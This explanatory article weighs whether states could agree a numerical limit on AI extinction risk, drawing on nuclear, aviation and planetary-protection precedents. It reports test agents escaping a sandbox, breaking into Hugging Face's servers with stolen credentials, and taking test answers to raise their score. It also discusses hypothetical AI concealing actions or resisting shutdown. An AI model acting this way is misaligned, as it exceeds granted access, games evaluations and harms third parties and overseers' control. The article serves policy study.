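# Could the World Agree on a Tolerable Risk of Human Extinction from AI?

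## The question and the terms it uses

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the probability that AI causes the death of all humans over some stated period. The concern is mostly about future frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and above all about superintelligence, AI that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. A small number of companies build frontier models, and some people who work there put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10% or more. Regulators of aircraft and reactors use risk limits thousands or millions of times lower. Whether states could agree on how much of this risk to tolerate, and then keep to the agreement, depends on science, politics and strategy, and on what people mean by words such as "tolerable", "threshold" and "agreement".

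### How AI could cause extinction

Researchers describe two main ways AI could lead to human extinction. People could use it to build weapons, or they could lose control of the AI itself. A model that can coach a biologist through difficult laboratory steps can also coach a terrorist. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to prepare, reports that several companies released models with added safeguards in 2025 after their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

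Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. Developers train a model by rewarding results that score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, so it may learn something other than what they meant. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. A far more capable system whose goal differed slightly from the intended one might conceal its actions or resist shutdown, since it could not reach its goal once switched off. The damage it could do depends on what people have connected it to. A customer service chatbot would have few ways to do harm, while a system with access to cloud computers might copy itself elsewhere. In Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, the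 nightmare scenario is that AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain the process.

Neither route would easily kill everyone. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, describes how a three-person team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The team's findings only partly supported this. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would most likely live, and a few thousand survivors could eventually restore the species. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people. But the team judged that a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone, provided that something also reached the communities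 that would isolate themselves. It also found that a few hundred megatons of certain very potent greenhouse gases would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

To carry out any of this, an AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to win human help and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. If that is right, a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen is more likely to cause an immense catastrophe than extinction, and the risk of extinction comes mainly from AI systems that nobody can stop, regardless of who started them. The team examined only three familiar threats and asked whether an AI could succeed, not whether one would try, so its work does not give a probability of extinction.

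### Why the question became political in 2026

This was a specialists' debate for years. Two events in 2026 carried it into legislatures and the United Nations.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, using software tools. OpenAI (2026) describes how it happened. Its staff were running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can turn software flaws into working attacks, on a group of models that included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. To measure the models' full ability, they had reduced the models' usual refusals and left off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity. The models had no direct internet connection, only a proxy server that fetched software packages for them. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy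 and worked their way through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws to take those solutions from its production database. The agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, according to Fortune (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

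Nothing in this account suggests that the models aimed to do harm. They were pursuing a test score. The problem was the same as with the misplaced coin, on a much larger scale, because the developers wanted to measure skill and the models went for the answers. OpenAI had also deliberately switched off safeguards. Bengio and colleagues had judged in February that existing systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, and the breach does not quite refute them, because people did stop the agents. But the agents had escaped from an environment that OpenAI considered highly isolated, and Hugging Face's security team had already begun containing the intrusion when OpenAI's staff got in touch. Two members of the US Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, named the incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging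 Face*, the bill would require large developers to have the technical means to throttle their systems.

The other event, reported in *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), was Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on the social network X that the two companies were racing to superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Axios noted that many people took Hubinger's reply, which came weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public, for a blunder or fear marketing.

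The marketing explanation fits Coxon badly, since he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Still, his alarm goes beyond his direct evidence. He had worked at Anthropic for only four months and had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that competition would make it cut corners later. Both he and Hubinger held that current models are no extinction threat, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Their warning concerns the systems the companies are trying to build next.

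The warning was viewed over 110 million times and had political consequences. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and several company leaders called for slower development. On 21 September, the leaders of 20 countries and the European Union jointly declared in New York that frontier AI must remain under human control. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the leaders cited the rogue AI systems and the warnings from scientists and executives. The United States and China did not sign.

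### Acceptable, tolerable and intolerable risk

The vocabulary for such limits comes from industrial safety, and British nuclear regulators define it with unusual care. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, reporting on a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on how much nuclear risk workers and the public should tolerate. HSE published *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* in 1988 and revised it in 1992.

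HSE calls a risk acceptable if people are prepared to take it "pretty well as it is". It calls a risk tolerable if people are willing to live with it for certain benefits, are confident that someone is properly controlling it, and expect it to be reduced further wherever possible. An intolerable risk is so great, or its outcome so bad, that society must refuse it. (Nuclear regulators usually write "unacceptable" instead of "intolerable", which is the usual word in AI policy.) A government that tolerates a risk is therefore not calling it small, and is still expected to reduce it where possible.

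Britain's current nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), keeps these definitions in its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that ONR treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Most nuclear activities fall between these limits, where the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" by adding each further safety measure unless its cost would be grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes.

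The upper line is less strict than it sounds. Most of ONR's numerical targets are guidance for inspectors and are not legally binding. ONR can let a site operate above a target if the operator shows that it has no reasonably practicable way to cut the risk in the short term. Some stores of hazardous material, for example, cannot simply shut down.

Two features of this scheme matter for AI. First, HSE wrote that the final judgement on whether a risk is tolerable belongs to the people who bear it and not to experts alone. Everyone bears the risk of extinction, including the citizens of states that have no frontier AI company and little say over the ones that exist. Second, ONR does not use its numerical framework for security, the part of nuclear regulation that most resembles the AI problem. This is because a thief or saboteur is an "intelligent adversary" who plans, and ONR does not think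 such a threat lends itself to numerical estimates. A terrorist with a capable model is such an adversary, and an AI system that resisted its overseers would behave like one.

### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

A threshold is a value, set in advance, above which a company or regulator must take further safety measures. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three kinds of threshold by what each measures.

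A risk threshold limits the probability of a given harm. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do. OpenAI places a model in its "High" category for cyber risk if, for example, it can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A compute threshold is based on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in single operations known as FLOP. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP (ten trillion trillion) counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider has stricter duties.

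The three differ in how closely they track danger and how easy they are to apply. Training compute is easy for an inspector to measure and for a developer to forecast before training starts, but it is a very imperfect guide to harm. Capabilities are a better guide and can still be tested. A risk threshold directly expresses what people care about, but estimates of AI risk remain highly unreliable. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Most developers skip the first step. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds that frontier AI companies mostly use capabilities as a stand-in for risk, without stating how likely or how severe a harm they would accept.

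Some campaigners prefer a red line, which bans an act or capability regardless of its estimated probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists the Global Call for AI Red Lines among efforts with signatories from around the world.

### Declarations, commitments, standards and treaties

International agreements differ mainly in who makes the promise and what happens if they break it. A declaration, such as the September declaration, states governments' shared intent but creates no legal duties. Its signatories want common standards, ways to verify them, and perhaps an international institution that would convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. The Straits Times reports no figure for how much risk they would allow.

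A voluntary commitment is a more specific promise, often by companies, that no court enforces. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 AI developers promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Each company then set its own thresholds, so the same model could cross one company's threshold but not another's. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, found that OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, that Google DeepMind's depends on the additional harm expected from it, and that Anthropic had dropped its cyber category in February 2026 without ever settling on a threshold for it.

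A technical standard is a document in which experts, working through a standards body, specify how to do something, such as how an organisation should manage risk. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers risk management in general, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of AI. Companies have to follow a standard only where a law or contract requires it. Ziosi and colleagues point out that existing AI standards mainly address narrow systems and largely predate frontier AI.

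A binding treaty creates duties between states under international law. For example, members of the Convention on Nuclear Safety must report on how they carry it out. The UK government reported for the 2005 review that none of its nuclear installations had needed significant corrective action to comply. A treaty need not set a numerical risk limit, and a domestic law can bind companies without any treaty. California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Anterola and colleagues use as benchmarks, define a catastrophic risk partly by its size (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars in damage) but set no maximum probability.

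As far as published research shows, no treaty or international body has set a numerical limit on extinction risk from AI. Governments came closest at Seoul, where 27 nations and the EU signed a statement of their intent to identify thresholds beyond which risks would be severe without adequate safeguards.

### What "feasible" means

People may mean different things when they call an agreement feasible or infeasible. An agreement is technically possible if scientists and inspectors could do what it requires, such as estimating the risk and detecting a hidden training run. It is politically obtainable if the governments whose consent it needs would sign it, which for frontier AI means at least the United States and China. It is stable if the parties would keep complying even when tempted to break it.

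States could sign a limit on extinction risk that nobody knows how to measure, and they might keep it for years because nobody could show a breach. A strict cap on training compute would be much easier to check, and for that reason harder to get states to accept. Stability is also difficult because restraint by one developer does little good if its rivals carry on. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem" and that Google DeepMind regards its own safeguards as effective for society only if others provide similar protection. They expect stricter companies to face pressure to relax their standards where thresholds differ or outsiders cannot audit them. Coxon, describing the same logic from the inside, wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes but believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.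 Governments that distrust each other could reason the same way about a treaty.

The parties to an agreement on tolerable extinction risk would have to state what the limit covers, choose a number, and find a way to estimate the risk closely enough to compare it with that number. They would also need to settle who decides, turn the number into rules that inspectors can check, verify that states and companies follow those rules, and get the United States and China to join and stay.

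## Stating what a limit on extinction risk would cover

The parties could not keep or break a promise to hold the risk of extinction "below one in a million" until they had settled five details: the outcome that counts, the period, the activities covered, the bearer (the party that has to stay under the limit) and the baseline (the situation against which they measure the risk).

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), which proposes bringing AI companies' practices closer to those of older industries, gives as a sample limit a chance of no more than 10% a year that a large language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This limit specifies an outcome and a period, but not whether the 10% applies to each model or to all models combined. If it applied to each model, and ten models reached the limit with independent risks, the chance of at least one such attack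 in a year would be about 65%.

### Extinction, loss of control or mass death

Extinction is the outcome people most want to prevent, and it is easy to define, but a limit on extinction alone would permit high risks of other catastrophes. A developer could run a large risk of causing a plague that killed all but a few hundred thousand people and still truthfully report an extinction risk near zero.

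Permanent loss of control is closer than extinction to what developers can study, since they can test whether a model evades its overseers. A limit on it would also cover futures in which people survive but never regain control. It would not cover the escape of agents from OpenAI's test in July 2026, because people stopped them. Negotiators would have to decide in advance when a loss becomes permanent, because nobody could enforce the limit afterwards.

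The limit could be set on a number of deaths, which are easier to count. The figure of 50 casualties in the California and New York laws is far too low for this, and a billion deaths would be more suitable. Any event that kills everyone also kills a billion people, so a limit on the probability of a billion deaths also limits extinction risk. But this wider outcome includes pandemics that terrorists start with some help from AI, so states would have to agree on what AI had caused. Koessler and colleagues start from the legal "but for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. They suggest narrowing the test, perhaps to direct effects, because otherwise a vast number of slight contributions would count.

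Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, would extend the limit much further, to large-scale discrimination and economic loss. They worry that a focus on single catastrophes neglects harm that builds up slowly. That is a fair argument about domestic regulation, but in an agreement on extinction, nobody could add these different harms into one total.

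The limit must also be stricter if it covers a narrower outcome, because that outcome is only part of the danger. US regulators of rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, about the same total. States could likewise set separate limits for permanent loss of control and for mass death from misuse. This is probably the most workable wording, since the evidence for the two is so different. The two limits would have to add up to no more than the total risk the states would accept from both.

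### A year, a century or a model

If the risk in each year is p, the chance of disaster within n years is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Over a century, a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 gives a chance of about 1%, and a yearly risk of 1% gives about 63%. Evan Hubinger's figure of 10% within a decade is roughly 1% a year if spread evenly.

Koessler and colleagues think that a 12-month period may suit AI, because it matches the business cycle and people can assess a short period more easily than a long one. They also note that building a biological weapon may take several years, so a model could cause harm after the 12 months end. States could address this by counting all the harm that a year's activity will eventually cause, but they would then need the long-term forecasts that a short period was meant to avoid.

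A yearly limit also suits some kinds of extinction risk better than others. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner's choice. The planner accepts a one-time extinction risk at the moment AI takes over only if it is below 0.28%, and never accepts a continuing risk that grows with humanity's consumption per head. If nearly all the danger lies in the arrival of superintelligence, a yearly limit would be very restrictive for a year or two, and governments would be tempted to average those years with the safer years around them. A limit per century permits that averaging. It caps the risk that later generations inherit, but one generation could use the whole allowance on a single gamble.

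A limit per model has the advantage of applying to a decision a company makes, such as whether to train or release a system. But the total risk then depends on how many models there are. A hundred models at 1 in 10,000 each would bring the total back to about 1%. Developers who update their systems every few weeks could also keep disputing what counts as a new model.

Space scientists found a way to combine these. In the 1960s they feared that microbes on spacecraft would contaminate Mars before anyone could look for life there. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, set a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet during the whole "period of biological exploration". *Evolution of the Planetary Protection Policy* (Tennen, 2002) reports that COSPAR's 1969 version ended the period in 1988. With a fixed total and end date, planners could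 estimate how many missions would fly and give each one a share of the allowed risk.

### Training, internal use and release

Release is the easiest activity for outsiders to see, and terrorists and criminals mostly need access to a model before they can misuse it. But a limit on release alone would not have covered the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during an internal test. It would also give companies a reason to keep their strongest systems in-house, where a loss of control could begin even if no customer used them.

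A limit that covers training gives states their earliest chance to intervene and includes the period when a thief might steal a half-finished model. Risk estimates are least reliable then, because nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. It seems best to count everything a developer does with a model from the start of training onwards, and to let the developer divide its risk allowance among the stages. The limit should also cover harm anywhere in the world. The US nuclear regulator considers people within a mile of a plant for individual risk and within 50 miles for societal risk, but Koessler and colleagues point out that AI companies serve the whole world and the harm could occur anywhere.

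### Dividing a world total

The people at risk care about the total risk from all sources. But no one can sign a treaty on behalf of the whole world, and a company can control only its own conduct, so a world limit has to be divided into smaller ones. If the world limit were one in a million a year, three developers with equal shares would each have a limit of about 2.8 in 100 million a month.

| Developers | Each one's share per year | Each one's share per month | World total if all keep the three-way share |
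|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3 million | 2.8 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 1 in 5 million | 1.7 in 100 million | 1.7 in a million |
| 10 | 1 in 10 million | 0.8 in 100 million | 3.3 in a million |
| 30 | 1 in 30 million | 0.3 in 100 million | 10 in a million |

Aviation regulators faced the same problem within a single aeroplane. The guidance document *AMJ 25.1309* starts from a total risk of 1 in 10 million per flight hour for serious accidents caused by an aeroplane's systems. Nobody can tell whether a design meets that total without analysing all its systems together. The document therefore assumes, "arbitrarily" in its own word, that about 100 kinds of failure could prevent safe flight and landing, and allots each of them a hundredth of the total, which is the well-known aviation figure of 1 in a billion.

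The division of risk stops at the individual aeroplane design. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US aviation regulator, explains that a catastrophic failure should not occur on any airliner the rule covers, but that officials check compliance one design at a time, so adding designs can increase total risk. This is tolerable in aviation because people count crashes and regulators can tighten the rules afterwards.

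Adding up shares errs on the side of caution, since the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gives two reasons the true total may be smaller. If two AIs go rogue and either would have killed everyone, the second adds nothing, and developers who use similar technology will tend to be safe or unsafe together. Interaction between AIs could raise the total, however. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) suggests that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them. That risk belongs to no single developer, so a careful agreement would reserve part of the total for it.

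States would argue over the division, and COSPAR's limit shows how such an argument can end. According to NASA's *When Biospheres Collide* (2015), COSPAR gave the United States and the Soviet Union 4.4 in 10,000 each and all other nations together 1.2 in 10,000. The two countries already launching probes to the planets thus got 88% of the allowance. The same split of a one-in-a-million limit on AI risk would give the United States and China 4.4 in 10 million each and leave 1.2 in 10 million for all other nations together, however many they became.

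Existing developers have good reason to object to equal shares. When a fourth developer joins three others, each of their shares falls by a quarter, so a company that was just inside its limit now exceeds it without having changed anything. Newcomers can answer that their citizens bear the risk too, and that fixed shares would turn a head start into a legal right. A country with no frontier developer might even ask for a share in order to leave it unused.

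Dividing the allowance by planned activity sounds more neutral, but it would reward whichever AI company announced the most models. Someone would also need the authority to set the shares, which is a separate dispute. A NASA official had that authority over the American allowance, and split it according to the type of mission and the number of similar missions expected. The official could also revise the shares. The two Viking missions to Mars started with 7.2 in 100,000 each, and their combined allowance rose to 20 in 100,000 because earlier Mariner missions had gone well.

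### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk, while marginal risk is the difference one model or developer makes compared with a baseline. Williams and colleagues list several baselines in use, including what people can do without AI, the models available in some earlier year, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model.

There is a good case for using marginal risk. Catastrophes are rare and nobody has data on the total risk, but testers can compare what people achieve with and without a model. For dangers that predate AI, such as terrorism, it would also be odd to hold a developer responsible for all of the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats a model as a special concern when it offers more than a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. Koessler and colleagues also prefer marginal risk for dangers that predate AI, provided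 that the increase is stated in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

Rogue AI is different because the danger did not exist before AI. Its marginal risk equals its absolute risk when the baseline is a world without AI. The two differ only when the baseline includes other people's AI, and marginal risk is then a poor guide to the total.

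A reader of the LessWrong post worked through an extreme case in which three developers are each 80% likely to build a superintelligence that could kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it does not. The first superintelligence built determines the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so each developer adds 2.9 percentage points to the risk from the other two. All three would pass a rule that no developer may add more than three points.

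Risks that are each within the limit can still add up. Suppose that each new model may add at most one in a million to the existing risk. Ten developers that each release four models a year could add 40 in a million a year, and every model would become part of the baseline for the next. A developer whose planned model would exceed the limit could also build it in several smaller steps. Ziosi and colleagues warn of a "boiling frog" in which the absolute risk rises undetected. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers at least disclose whether their baseline includes existing AI. A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, would make the rise visible, but someone would still have to add up the risks from all developers.

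Companies have already written this reasoning into their policies. Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI's safeguards stayed stronger than the rival's. Meta counted a model as critical only if the harm would not occur without "this particular model". Meta argued, in a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that this avoids blaming a model for a capability that does not enable harm. But if two companies released equally dangerous models, and either model would enable the harm, neither would count as critical. Williams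 and colleagues imagine a similar case in which a worker is employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each employer could say that its own mine's dust made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each one liable.

States can reason in the same way. *Planetary Contamination II*, published in Science in 1967, argued that no American restraint could bring the chance of contaminating Mars or Venus below the level that Soviet probes had already set, so the United States should keep its contribution to some fraction of the Soviet one. The paper was right about unilateral restraint, but its rule lets the least careful party set the total. If the permitted fraction were a half, the world would face one and a half times whatever risk the Soviet Union chose to run. An absolute limit on the total, with a share for each state, avoids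 this, but only if the parties also agree what happens to the other shares when one state exceeds its own.

### Signs of a badly stated limit

Every developer could comply with its own limit while their combined risk exceeds the limit for the whole world. Ten developers that each stay under one in a million a year could together come close to ten in a million. Someone has to add up the risks, which is impossible if one company reports risk per model, another per year and a third only relative to its rivals.

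Other signs would come sooner. Companies might move their riskiest work to activities the limit didn't cover, or split one large release into several small ones. Governments might cite a rival's conduct as the reason to relax their own rules.

Negotiators could find disagreements before signing by giving each delegation the same hypothetical case. For example, a company in one state trains a model, a data centre in a second state runs it, and a citizen of a third uses it to start a pandemic that kills 90 million people three years later. Each delegation would have to say whether the event counts toward the limit, in which year, and against whose share.

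## Choosing how much risk to accept

Once delegations had agreed on what a limit covers, they would still need to choose a number. Proposed figures, and those negotiators could borrow from other fields, range from far below one in a billion a year to more than one in three. Their proponents mostly agree that AI could be very dangerous, but they disagree about whom to count, what to compare AI with, and what would happen without an agreement.

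### Limits from industry

Negotiators would probably look first at limits that governments already apply to deadly risks. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, for example, uses two bounds, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) notes that US regulators want the chance of damage to a reactor's core to stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. But core damage may kill nobody. Part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in 1979 without any immediate deaths.

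The British figures are easy to apply to AI because they limit the risk to each individual. If AI has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone this year, each person has at least that chance of dying from it. If the British government applied its nuclear rule to AI, it would therefore reject any higher risk, without needing a theory about future generations.

That figure is very loose as a limit on extinction, though. ONR applies it to people exposed to a particular plant. Applied to all 8 billion people, a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year means 800,000 deaths a year on average, and even one in a million means 8,000. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) does the same calculation for the release of a single AI model and calls the result "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

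The aviation figure of one in a billion is for each flight hour, so it is less strict than it sounds. At that hourly rate, an AI system that ran continuously for a year (8,760 hours) would have a risk of about 1 in 114,000, which lies between the two British figures. The aviation figure is also a limit for an accident that kills a few hundred people.

Regulators usually demand a lower probability where an accident would kill more people. FAA guidance lets a fault that slightly adds to the crew's workload occur up to once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault that could kill a few people should occur no more than once in 10 million hours, and one that could destroy the aeroplane no more than once in a billion. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price wants the same principle applied to AI. He calculates a rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million commercial flights, based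 on about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, and offers this as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI. The bound is crude partly because AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight.

How quickly the permitted probability should fall as the number of deaths rises is a matter of judgement. The simplest rule keeps the average number of deaths per year constant, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a tenth as likely. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs many large dams, uses this rule for part of its safety guideline. Suppose the rule allows a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 100 people. It would then allow a 1 in 800 billion yearly chance of one that kills all 8 billion people. Engineers did not intend the rule for accidents of that size, and nobody could show that any technology met such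 a limit.

One reason to be stricter still is that extinction would leave nobody to respond, whereas survivors of a dam failure can help the injured, pay compensation and build better dams. The rule of constant average deaths leaves out this difference, so the British upper figure is hard to defend as anything more than a ceiling.

### The risk that nature imposes

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, compares the risk from AI with the background risk of extinction from natural causes. A new danger adds little to people's total risk if it is tiny compared with one they already live with. This kind of comparison has a precedent in the US nuclear regulator's safety goals, under which a plant should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of accidental death.

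The natural rate of human extinction must be low, because humans have been around for roughly 300,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in ten trillion. With a risk of 1 in 100,000, it would be 5%. The natural rate is therefore very probably below 1 in 100,000, although this inference is weaker than it looks, since only a species that had survived could make it. Asteroids suggest a much lower figure. The one that killed off the dinosaurs hit 66 million years ago, and there has been no impact on that scale since, which puts the risk at around 1 in 100 million a year. A limit of 0.1% of that would be 1 in 100 billion a year.

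The problem with this approach is that people have no choice about natural risks and get nothing in return for bearing them. Supporters of AI expect large benefits, including protection from other dangers. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in exchange for continued AI development, and put his own at 2%. Aaronson argues that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it.

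This is a good argument only if the other threats are large enough. An AI that carried a 2% risk of extinction would make people safer only if it removed more than two percentage points of extinction risk from other sources. Natural hazards don't pose that much risk. Nuclear war probably doesn't either, since the RAND team concluded that some people would most likely survive even if every warhead were launched. Engineered pandemics are a better candidate, but AI may make them more likely. Aaronson's 2% might still be reasonable if AI prevented catastrophes short of extinction or made life much better, but the case for accepting it would then depend on those benefits rather than on a better chance of human survival.

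### Arthur Compton's three in a million

People working on AI often cite a limit on the risk of ending the world that dates from the Manhattan Project. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry to Arthur Compton, who directed the project's laboratory in Chicago. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*. According to her article, quoted in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020), Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower.

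Some later writers have misreported this figure. Engels and colleagues give 3 in 100,000. Horgan (2015), in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives one in three million, as does The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The highest of these is 90 times the lowest. The 1959 wording supports three in a million, and so does Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*. But its writer, Philip Ball, wonders how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's remarks repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

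None of these accounts cites a wartime document that contains the limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that no such probability ever existed, because ignition was "simply impossible". He relied on the argument that the air would lose energy by radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Yiu reports that even at 11 billion kelvin, fusion would produce only a thousandth of the energy lost. The physicists were a little less sure at the time than Bethe was later. Häggström notes that their 1946 report ends with a call for further work because the experimental foundations were unsatisfactory. Still, they had a margin of safety that followed from known physical laws, and nobody has anything like it for controlling superintelligence.

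Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety, and colleagues including Engels define the "Compton constant" as the probability that superintelligence escapes human control. Tegmark told The Guardian that he put the probability at 90%. He urged companies to calculate their own figures, hoping that a consensus would create the political will for global safety rules.

The Compton constant is a quantity to estimate, so it does not determine how much risk to accept, but it helps show what a given limit would mean if developers took that risk repeatedly. If they take a risk p at regular intervals τ, the chance that humans are still in control falls to one half after τ × ln(½) / ln(1 − p). With a risk of 1% every month, this "control half-life" is 69 months, less than six years. With a risk of three in a million every month, it is about 19,000 years.

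### One per cent a month

*How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, seriously proposes a figure of that size. The group's preferred rule would limit the risk that each company may run, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month.

The derivation starts from the period between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outdoes top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. For the sake of example, the group supposes that this period would last 1.5 years at full speed and carry a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the limit in force, it supposes, the chance could fall to around 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months. At 1% each, the chance of a takeover is 1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup>, or about 42%, so the arithmetic is sound. (A total of exactly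 40% requires 0.94% a month. The full-speed total of 75% corresponds to about 2.5%.)

The weak point is the 18-month estimate, which assumes companies move at full speed, although the limit is meant to slow them down. The group estimates elsewhere that the United States could gain at most a year or so by slowing down on its own. An extra year would make the period 30 months. If three companies each ran a 1% risk a month for that long, the chance of a takeover would be 60%, and keeping it to 40% would require a monthly limit of about 0.57%. Because slower companies take risks over more months, a monthly limit also needs a cap on total risk.

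The group calls its 1% figure "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation's one in a billion. It accepts the figure because it bases the target on what the United States could achieve alone while China regulates too little. A much stricter limit would then let less careful developers take the lead. The group would tighten the limit if China did the same and relax it if China sped up. It also thinks even 1% would be hard to achieve, since capabilities would be changing very fast and each company would need plans for events such as a training run that produces a stronger model than anyone expected.

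These are reasons for a national government to adopt the figure if there is no treaty, but not for states to write it into one. Three companies that each used their full 1% would together run a risk of about 30% a year, five times the yearly chance of collapse that led to emergency repairs on New York's Citicorp Center in 1978. The group expects an international agreement to gain years and perhaps decades, and hopes it would avoid a risk of 40%.

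### What the benefits might be worth

Economists approach the number from the other side and ask how much risk the benefits would justify. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides for how many years, T, people should use AI. Each year of use raises consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of extinction. In the summary that the Princeton Bendheim Center for Finance (2025) gives of a talk by Jones, the planner maximises the probability of survival times the utility of consumption:

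e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c<sub>0</sub>e<sup>gT</sup>)

Here c<sub>0</sub> is consumption today and u is the utility people get from consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption. That point eventually comes because, as people grow richer, they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from more income. Jones takes a year of life to be worth about six times a year's consumption today. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, which is more than six, so the planner goes ahead.

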